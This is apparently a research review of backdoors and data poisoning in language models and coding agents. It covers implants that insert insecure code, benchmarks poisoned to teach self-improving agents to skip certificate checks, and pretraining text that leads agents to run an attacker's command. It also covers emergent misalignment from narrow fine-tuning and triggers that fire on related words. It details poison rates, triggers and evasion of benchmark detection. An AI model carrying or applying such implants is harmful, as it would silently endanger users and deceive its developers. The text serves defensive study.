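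On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, all three backdoored models scored 0.07 lower than the originals. The 7B model, for example, fell from 7.89 to 7.82. Repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.05. The consistency of the drop across models suggests that it is real, but it is far too small to influence anyone's choice of model. MT-Bench is also an odd test for this purpose because the attack changed how the models use tools, which a conversation test doesn't measure. Multiple-choice tests can similarly miss damage to a model's writing. The result shows that the assistants could still talk well, but not whether they had become worse agents. Hu and colleagues likewise found no sign of their pretraining backdoors in clean benchmark scores.

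### Working code that is not secure

Most coding benchmarks test only whether a program works, so a model could pass even if it put a security hole in every program rather than only when triggered. Longer tests would not detect such payloads because the scoring ignores them.

A transcript published by Wu and colleagues shows that a model can write insecure code that passes functional tests without any implant. They asked Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to rebuild part of a Java application that imports archives of settings. The agent read eleven related files, wrote the missing code and its own tests, and added more tests after finding and fixing a bug. Its solution passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it read uploaded files in a way that lets them create arbitrary objects inside the program. Two other agents used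 the safe version of the same file reader and passed every test. A benchmark with only functional tests would have scored the three solutions equally.

The benchmark of Wu and colleagues counts a task as solved only if the program passes both functional and security tests, and the security tests carry out a real attack on the running program. The six agents scored between 16.4% and 25.1% on this joint measure, although most of their code worked. Scoring security alone is not enough, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, also recommends the joint score. It describes one method that looked best when researchers counted only how many of the working programs were secure, but often achieved this by breaking programs that had worked.

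A joint score gives a tester some chance of noticing an always-active flaw. Suppose an implant made half of the best agent's secure solutions insecure. The agent's joint score would drop from about 25% to about 12.5%, while its functional score stayed the same. The standard error for 450 tasks is about 2 points, so the drop would be obvious to anyone who had the original model's result. Without that result, the model would look somewhat weaker than its competitors, the lowest of which scored 16.4%.

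An implant that introduces just one kind of flaw would be much harder to detect. Only 21 of the 450 tasks concern the unsafe reading of stored data, the weakness in the Kimi-K3 example. The six agents solved an average of 19% of these securely, or about four. An implant that spoiled all four would lower the joint score by less than 1 point, which is within the normal variation. On tasks that test whether programs reveal data they should withhold, the agents' average joint score was 0.7%, so an implant that always introduced that flaw would barely lower the overall score.

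The normal rate of insecure code also depends heavily on the tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes results from BaxBench, an older benchmark of 392 web-server programs in which each program is also attacked. In one set of results, 86.2% of the programs worked, and 56.1% both worked and withstood the attacks. The second figure is more than twice the best joint score that Wu and colleagues report for their harder tasks. A tester therefore cannot use a single rate of flaws as the threshold for suspicion across all tasks.

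Prompts also affect how secure a model's code is. On BaxBench, a general reminder to follow good security practice raised the joint score from 56.1% to 66.1%. Wu and colleagues added a single sentence asking for secure code and reran four of their agents. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2% and two others gained about 16 points each, with little change in how much of their code worked. An implanted flaw might persist despite such a reminder, but so can ordinary flaws, so a tester can't identify an implant from a weak response alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, and nobody has suggested that it contains an implant.

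Joint scoring does little to detect a backdoor with a rare trigger. Without the trigger, the model's code is as secure as before, and the arithmetic for a 500-task test applies to security tests as well as functional ones. Joint scoring would help more if the trigger were a common kind of task, such as encrypting a file, because a security benchmark is likely to include such tasks.

### Poisoned benchmarks as a way in

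An attacker can also use benchmarks to install the behaviour. Some experimental coding agents improve themselves by attempting test tasks, studying the results and rewriting their own instructions or tools, while the underlying model's parameters stay the same. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether an attacker who controlled only the test tasks could make such an agent write insecure code elsewhere. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler that would put a hidden flaw into programs, including new versions of itself.

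Roesner and Kohno's main poisoned benchmark had five tasks, each requiring a function that fetches a web page over an encrypted connection. Such a function should normally check the site's certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. The test servers' certificates would fail this check, so only functions that skipped it could pass. Skipping it makes sense for some internal servers, but on the open internet it lets an eavesdropper pose as the site. They then gave the improved agents ten ordinary tasks involving public websites, three times each.

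The attack worked on two published systems without any change to their instructions. SICA, short for Self-Improving Coding Agent, wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts after each of two runs with Qwen3.5-397B and one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hyperagents did the same after both of its runs with Sonnet 4.5. Both systems wrote secure code every time after improving themselves on a clean version of the benchmark. A committee of three model reviewers must approve each change to SICA. The reviewers raised concerns about complexity and testing but let the insecure instruction through.

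The agents in these experiments started out writing secure code, which failed the poisoned tests. They reached full marks on the benchmark by learning to write insecure code, so anyone who followed their progress by the score would have seen steady improvement.

The attack failed on the published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system. Its instructions are to look for general improvements and avoid changes that suit only particular tasks, and in early trials it never built the insecure tool that the attack required. To get further, Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions, which their imagined attacker could not do. The result then depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent built and used tools that produced insecure code, and all 30 solutions were insecure after both runs. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it built an insecure tool in one of two runs but never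 used it. With Sonnet 4.5, it built tools that were safe by default, and the solutions were secure. The attack had succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in the other two systems, so a cautious model is not enough protection by itself.

Success also depended on the choice of flaw. The researchers tried to teach the agents a true backdoor, in which a program returns confidential data when it receives a certain keyword, but this mostly failed because the models treated the keyword as a peculiarity of the one program in front of them. By contrast, models already know how to write code that skips a certificate check, and they readily applied this everywhere. A poisoned benchmark that encouraged agents to accept forged login tokens had mixed success, with the three systems producing insecure code in 43, 35 and 15 of 48 attempts.

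Once the behaviour was in place, further rounds on other benchmarks rarely removed it. Roesner and Kohno let one affected agent from each system continue on the clean version of the web-page tasks. All three scored 100% on the benchmark, but 28 to 30 of each agent's 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks remained insecure. A general security benchmark with an added certificate task did no better. Only a benchmark designed to penalise this flaw helped, reducing the number of insecure solutions to zero for SICA and Hyperagents and to 8 of 30 for the modified Darwin Gödel Machine. A defender could build such a benchmark only after learning what the flaw was.

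This kind of implant is easier to inspect than a fine-tuned one because it consists of written instructions and program code rather than changed parameters. A person or an ordinary security scanner could spot a line that turns off certificate checks. The benchmarks in the experiments contained only poisoned tasks. Tampering with a well-known benchmark would probably mean placing a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of normal ones, and Roesner and Kohno have not tested whether that would have the same effect.

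## Implants planted through pretraining text

An attacker who can only post text on the web succeeds only if a crawler collects the text and the developer's filters keep it. The model must then learn the behaviour from a tiny part of its training corpus and retain it through post-training, which the attacker cannot see or influence.

If this attacker can succeed, the case for silent and durable implants becomes much stronger, because nobody has tuned the model until its benchmark scores looked right. Some evidence of an implant also becomes harder to use. A defender can't compare the suspect model with a clean original if the base model was poisoned from the start, and scattered web documents may not leave the traces that Minder and colleagues found after training on small, uniform datasets. Sceptics about laboratory implants have less to object to, since researchers train whole models from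 scratch with the poison mixed in, although the models are small.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Separate models learned to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating their confidential instructions, or complying with harmful requests. Others learned to favour one product or one false fact over another without a trigger.

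The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. Its trigger produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, while outputs without the trigger were as fluent as a clean model's. The leaked instructions and the favouritism also survived to a measurable degree, but compliance with harmful requests did not. The trigger still made the models implanted with that behaviour ramble incoherently, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training to learn such a complex pattern. By contrast, some of the fine-tuned backdoors in "Sleeper Agents" outlasted safety training.

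In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues consider this rate practical, citing an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before its regular snapshots, which would come to about 0.27% of the dataset they sampled from. The gibberish backdoor also survived at a rate of 0.001%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter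 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behaviour.

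Gibberish is about the simplest payload, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. They also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. A payload that makes an agent act may need more poisoned data. In fine-tuning experiments by Syros and colleagues, about 240 poisoned examples were not enough to have an effect in unfamiliar projects.

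### Commands in place of gibberish

Hu and colleagues tested whether pretraining text alone could lead an agent to run an attacker's command. They used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Poisoned documents, roughly half a million short ones, made up 0.1% of the tokens.

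The trigger was either a rare string of punctuation or a file path containing a company's name, and the poison was either prose stating the rule or sample conversations. The researchers trained three models for each combination, using different random seeds, for a total of 36 poisoned models. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through clean post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

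The table gives attack success in percent after all of this training, for the poison that stated the rule. Each figure is the average of three copies, with the lowest and highest in brackets. "Any of 32" counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 samples contains the payload.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single sample | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single sample |
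|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7B | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| 4B | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

The 4B agent wrote the attacker's command about half the time with the file path, but only about once in 55 attempts (1.8%) with the rare string. If that 1.8% chance were the same for every prompt, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 samples. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor works on a minority of prompts, where about one sample in six contains the command. An attacker who uses the rare string therefore has to get it into the agent's input while the user is doing a suitable task.

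The test prompts partly explain the difference between the two triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, some of which mentioned a remote setup script, so a command that downloads and runs a script was a natural reply. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks such as checking logs and excluded requests to download or install anything. The 92.7% therefore comes from prompts that favoured such a command, though they are realistic because people do type such paths when they set up machines.

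The control tests are also stronger for the rare string. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a harmless identifier in otherwise identical prompts, and the payload almost never appeared. They report no similar test for the file path, such as making the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The poison clearly caused the behaviour, since unpoisoned models never wrote the command, but it remains uncertain how specific the path trigger is to one company. In the 4B model after fine-tuning, the trigger worked about equally well on paths that had appeared in the poison (92.2%) and on new ones (92.0%).

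Most of the backdoor's effect appeared during post-training. With the file path, the 4B model's average success rate by the any-of-32 count was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the base model's unfamiliarity with the conversation format. The clean fine-tuning that turned the model into a working agent also made the backdoor usable, so a developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed it.

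This post-training was light compared with what commercial developers do. The reinforcement learning lasted about nine hours and used tasks that each needed a single reply. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues did not test the effect of such a stage.

### Why stating the rule worked better

Sample conversations were much less effective as poison than prose. By the same any-of-32 count, the fully trained 4B agent reached 3.2% with the file path, compared with 92.7% for prose, and 0% with the rare string, compared with 10.5% for prose.

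Hu and colleagues suggest an explanation in which conversations teach the model a habit, while prose teaches it something closer to a belief. The habit is also tied to a particular layout of user and assistant turns. Outsiders don't know which layout a developer will use, so the researchers wrote the conversations in 32 public layouts other than the real one. Prose has no such layout, so the model can apply what it learns from prose in any of them. Earlier work showed that documents stating a false fact can lead a model to act on it.

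The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one in which prose taught the rule more firmly from the start or carried over better to the conversation format. With either kind of poison, attack success changed little after supervised fine-tuning, so the gap already existed when the model first learned the conversation format. Neither possibility would mean that prose resists later training better. Sample conversations can also have lasting effects, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues came from poison in that form.

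The success of prose makes filtering harder for a defender in either case. A filter can look for conversation markers in web text, but a technical note that states a rule looks much like any other.

### Clean scores

After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five multiple-choice tests of general ability, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. At the other two sizes, the averages were also within a point of each other. After reinforcement learning, the 4B agents trained on prose poison began their answer with the right command in 67.2% of 300 command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They matched the whole reference command in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. A score of about 65% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

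This is better evidence that the poison leaves benchmark scores intact than the scores Syros and colleagues report, because the clean models had the same training apart from the poison and the attacker did nothing to repair the scores. But Hu and colleagues trained only one clean model of each size, and on one of the five tests all the models scored close to guessing. Given this comparison, a loss of many points is very unlikely, but a loss of one point could go unnoticed.

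Poison does harm ordinary ability when there is enough of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ on clean text roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Halving the poison rate divides the damage by 2^a. Both C and a were higher in larger models, so under this law the damage also shrinks faster in larger models as the rate falls. Halder and colleagues studied higher poison rates than most attack studies, so their law may not hold at the rates an outsider could reach. They also did not measure any backdoor. To measure the increase, a developer would need an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, and can't train one without knowing that the corpus is poisoned.

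### Results with less poison

Hu and colleagues also trained models with much less poison, but only one model of each kind. At 4 billion parameters, with the rare string and prose poison, the fully trained agent produced the payload at least once for 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The lowest rate is very unlikely to work better for the attacker than one twenty times higher, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise.

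In single samples, the success rates at the two lower poison rates were 0.04% and 0.07%, or about 13 and 22 out of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so a trace of the backdoor survived. A chance of less than one in a thousand is of little use to an attacker who needs a particular machine to run the command, but it might still be useful to one who could expose a very large number of agents to the trigger.

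Hu and colleagues' attack failed completely with 250 documents. They tested both triggers at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the file path at 4 billion, and the payload never appeared after post-training. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, who used a simpler payload and measured it before post-training. Souly and colleagues' documents were also much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens against roughly 200, so 250 of them contain as many tokens as about 2,100 of the short ones. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents are therefore the fairer comparison, and the best of those reached only 1.4%. The 250-document figure is the best-known number in this area, but so far it applies only to behaviour much simpler than running a command.

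### Whether the text reaches a training corpus

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its filters had already run, so their results say nothing about the chance of getting that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this chance for comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

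P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters of one public pipeline. Multiplied together, these rates imply that a planted comment could get through both steps on about 0.13% of pages.

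At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, however, so 250 of them would contain only a small part of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. To get in half a million documents, as many as Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments, even if every one went to a page with a comment section. Their corpus was also very small by commercial standards.

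Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. They also assume an attacker could post on every page with comments, although only about 23% of the comment pages in their survey of platforms accepted comments without an account. On the other hand, a patient attacker could choose sites that are more likely to be crawled. The estimate shows that this route is possible, but the true odds could be much higher or lower.

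Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish from about 99% of poisoned documents and the trigger from about 93% of documents meant to teach compliance with harmful requests. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. Rewriting would probably disrupt a backdoor triggered by a rare string. It might be less effective against a rule about ordinary file paths stated in ordinary language, but Graf and colleagues did not test that kind of poison.

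Some people already use tools that feed bad text to crawlers, mostly to protest scraping, and their output provides direct evidence that planted text can reach pretraining data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of these tools, one of which serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. They found 564 different documents from three sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, the corpus that Hu and colleagues used, and found one page of machine-generated nonsense from these sites. The text arrived by the route a backdoor would need, though none of it was designed to install one.

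Filters did little to stop the faulty code. About two thirds of the code samples the researchers examined contained an error, yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the tool's faulty prose passed, depending on the pipeline. The filters screened for format and apparent quality, and none removed text because it was wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports that the poisoned code from *TrojanPuzzle* passed almost as often as the clean version.

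A filter that searched for the trigger and the payload might not catch an implant either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts, though neither appeared in the training text. They altered less than 0.005% of the tokens and saw no loss on benchmarks. They intended the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same approach.

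### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Hu and colleagues report that attack success rises with model size, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. When the poison is prose, at a rate of 0.1%, average attack success rises with each step in model size for both triggers, but the results for individual models overlap. With either trigger, attack success was higher in the most vulnerable 0.6B model than in the least vulnerable 1.7B model. With the rare string, the 1.7B and 4B models overlapped in the same way. With the file path, attack success was higher in every 4B model than in any smaller model.

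The single runs with less poison don't show a steady rise with model size. Hu and colleagues scaled each model's training set to its parameter count, as developers tend to do, and added 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string. The fully trained agents produced the payload for 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 1.7B result is more than twice the best result of the three 1.7B models that had about ten times as many poisoned documents. Either the length of training matters a lot or results vary so much between runs that one run per size can't show a trend.

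Other studies disagree about the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their instructions more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other payloads. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company to its rival, and found that the largest kept less of this preference after clean fine-tuning than the smallest. A 0.1% poison rate raised the preference by about 19 points in both models. Clean fine-tuning left 7.4 points of that increase in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. When the poison had no question-and-answer labels, none of the increase remained in the largest.

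The payloads may account for some of this. A preference for one company over another slightly shifts many possible answers, while a fixed command is a single string to memorise. Larger models memorise more, so they could be better at retaining the command and worse at retaining the preference. If so, the trend Hu and colleagues found might not extend to security flaws tailored to each program, which require more than memorisation.

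Souly and colleagues make a more modest claim, that a larger model doesn't need more poisoned documents than a small one. It has better support, from models of up to 13 billion parameters and three runs of each kind, though only for attacks that make the model produce gibberish. The claim is still enough to worry developers, because if the number of documents needed stays constant while training sets grow, attackers have more places to put them and the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the data a filter has to search.

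Three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, are too few to predict what would happen in a commercial model many times larger. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the pretraining budget to confirm the trend. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors at known rates in their own large pretraining runs and checking which ones survived.

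## Whether a narrow behaviour stays narrow

The clearest evidence that a narrow misbehaviour can spread comes from a GPT-4o experiment by Betley and colleagues, "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment" (*Nature*, January 2026). The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code, adapted from the "Sleeper Agents" data, with answers that each contained an unrequested security flaw.

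The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model scored the answers. About 20% were misaligned, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was only 6%. But the rate was much higher when questions resembled the training examples, reaching 65% for questions laid out like coding tasks in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that the model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%, so a buyer who ran that test might have seen a warning sign.

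Two control datasets suggest that the insecure code alone did not cause the change. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained on either dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, since a helpful assistant has an innocent reason to write insecure code for a teacher but not to give it, without saying so, to someone who wants a working program.

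In another version of the experiment, the training answers contained flaws only if the request included a short tag. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the tag was present, more often than the models trained without a tag, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. The misbehaviour still spread far beyond code, but a tester who didn't know the tag would have seen almost none of it.

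### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, to find the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

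They suggest that during pretraining a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code would strengthen a malicious character, because that makes such code more likely, and the character's other habits would come with it. The malicious behaviour also spread when they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, where the only signal is a score for each answer. A score carries very little information about how to be malicious in general, so the model had probably learned that pattern already.

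Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They used the original models' activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models gave less malicious answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Training examples written as code also produced, on average, less than half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as requests for advice. If misalignment does weaken with distance from the training data, ordinary conversation is a poor place to look for side effects of an insecure-code implant, because most conversation is unlike code.

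Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't just learn to write insecure code, which is all the training set shows. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise an answer from Soligo and colleagues. Becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned in one narrow way, and the result is more stable. To keep the behaviour narrow, a trainer has to add something that discourages the general solution, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

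L = L_task + λ·D_KL

Here L_task measures how badly the model reproduces the training answers, D_KL measures how far its word probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that drift. Soligo and colleagues found that this kind of penalty suppressed the spread, but a little more training without it brought the spread back.

Kaczér and colleagues tested several methods that a company could use to stop customers' fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. One method, a penalty applied during training, worked but also stopped the models from learning the narrow misbehaviour, probably because the researchers applied the penalty to the same examples that taught the misbehaviour. The best method was to mix in ordinary instruction data to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. This prevented most of the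 broad misalignment and still let the models learn the narrow behaviour. The researchers meant it as a safeguard, but it would also help somebody who wanted to train a narrow malicious behaviour into a model without side effects.

Stopping training early may be enough to keep a narrow behaviour narrow. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of their models saved throughout training. In the seven runs where insecure code caused broad misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment became statistically detectable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one, since the misalignment should then have appeared first. Early stopping didn't work for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared after the models had learned only about 39% of the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested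 29 training schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none improved general behaviour without a higher training loss. Training loss can keep falling after a model has learned to write insecure code reliably, which might explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

### Results on newer models

Training on insecure code causes broad misalignment less often than the GPT-4o result might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced that result, then ran the same training twice on each of 12 open-weight models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned both times. Three others did once. Small models can also become misaligned, but bad advice affects them more than insecure code does. Wang and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice.

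The widest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they report the shift

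Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. If the share of bad answers rises from 50% to 60%, the shift is 0.2. The average shift over all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and between about 0.2 and 0.3 for five other models. The two most recent models had the smallest shifts, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

This might mean that newer models keep narrow lessons narrow, but the evidence is weak. Domingues and colleagues used a common method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the additions did not reach the part that combines information from different words, so they suspect that the training had less effect on it. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

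After training on insecure code, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions was 0.00. The models have at most 70 billion parameters, so this fits the size threshold in the earlier study. But the same training shifted discrimination by 0.18, which a tester who relied on the standard questions would have missed.

Capability scores did not indicate how much a model's behaviour had shifted. Domingues and colleagues tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and the average score changed by less than 2 percentage points for six of the eight models. One of those six, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest shift in behaviour. Coherence was a better indicator. Several models rambled or misunderstood questions far more often after fine-tuning, and in the worst case the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points.

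Measurements of this effect also depend on details that have little to do with misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement over one proposed remedy to the length of the test prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but it attributes most of this apparent recovery to differences in answer length. One study's percentage for how far a behaviour spreads is therefore hard to apply to another study.

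### Triggers that fire on the wrong words

A backdoor can also fail to stay narrow because the model learns a looser trigger than the attacker intended. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, implanted three backdoors in each of two small chat models. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. They then tried pieces of each trigger on 50 requests, with these results for two of the triggers:

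| Trigger or fragment | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that the trigger for a backdoor is not unique. However, their comparison doesn't include requests without any trigger, and training a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general. That general weakening could account for most of Llama-2's 32% for a meaningless fragment like "gic". Qwen2.5's 6% suggests that the first backdoor did little to weaken its refusals, so the 18% for "Magic" is better evidence that words similar to the trigger can also activate the backdoor, although it comes to only nine requests out of 50.

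They also ran an automated search for other short strings that would set off the payload. Most of the strings it found were gibberish with no relation to the real triggers, yet for each of five models their average success rate on 712 harmful requests was within 3 points of the real triggers' rate. The search is closely based on a method for finding strings that make ordinary models stop refusing. Without the same search on unmodified models, it is unclear how many of these strings exploit the backdoor and how many would have worked without it.

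Loose triggers are the biggest problem for an attacker when their variants appear in ordinary text. "BadMag" is unlikely to appear by accident, but "2024" is common, and a backdoor that fires on it would often fire by mistake. The coding backdoors of Syros and colleagues were much more precise and almost never fired falsely. The matching clean examples in their training set may have taught the models when not to fire.

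Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. They were testing inoculation prompting, a safeguard in which the developer adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it without the instruction. The instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler when a question used the distinctive format. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and many also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but triggered the behaviour up to 90% of the time in others that differed only in the random seed used for training. The models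 seem to have learned to respond to a few shared words more than to the instruction's meaning, and even the person who trained them couldn't have predicted which words.

### Conditional flaws that nobody is known to have planted

Models can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these natural backdoors. They examined six code models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, on tasks such as finding bugs, searching for code and repairing it. For each wrong output they targeted, they searched for a short piece of text that would push a normally trained model towards it on many inputs. They report that such triggers were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target.

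The main cause they identify is bias in the training data. If a variable name happens to appear mostly in programs labelled as safe, a bug-finding model may learn to treat the name as a sign of safety. Seven aspects of the training procedure made little difference. The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to tell apart from clean inputs inside the model. Natural triggers also transferred between models trained on the same data, so an attacker could look for them in one model and use them against another.

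A search this thorough can find inputs that mislead almost any neural network, but Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that the inputs they found are different because they come from real patterns in the data. Either way, a defender who recovers a working trigger has not shown that anybody planted it. Most tasks in this study are narrower than writing a whole program, so the results are weaker evidence about models that produce insecure code in response to particular words.

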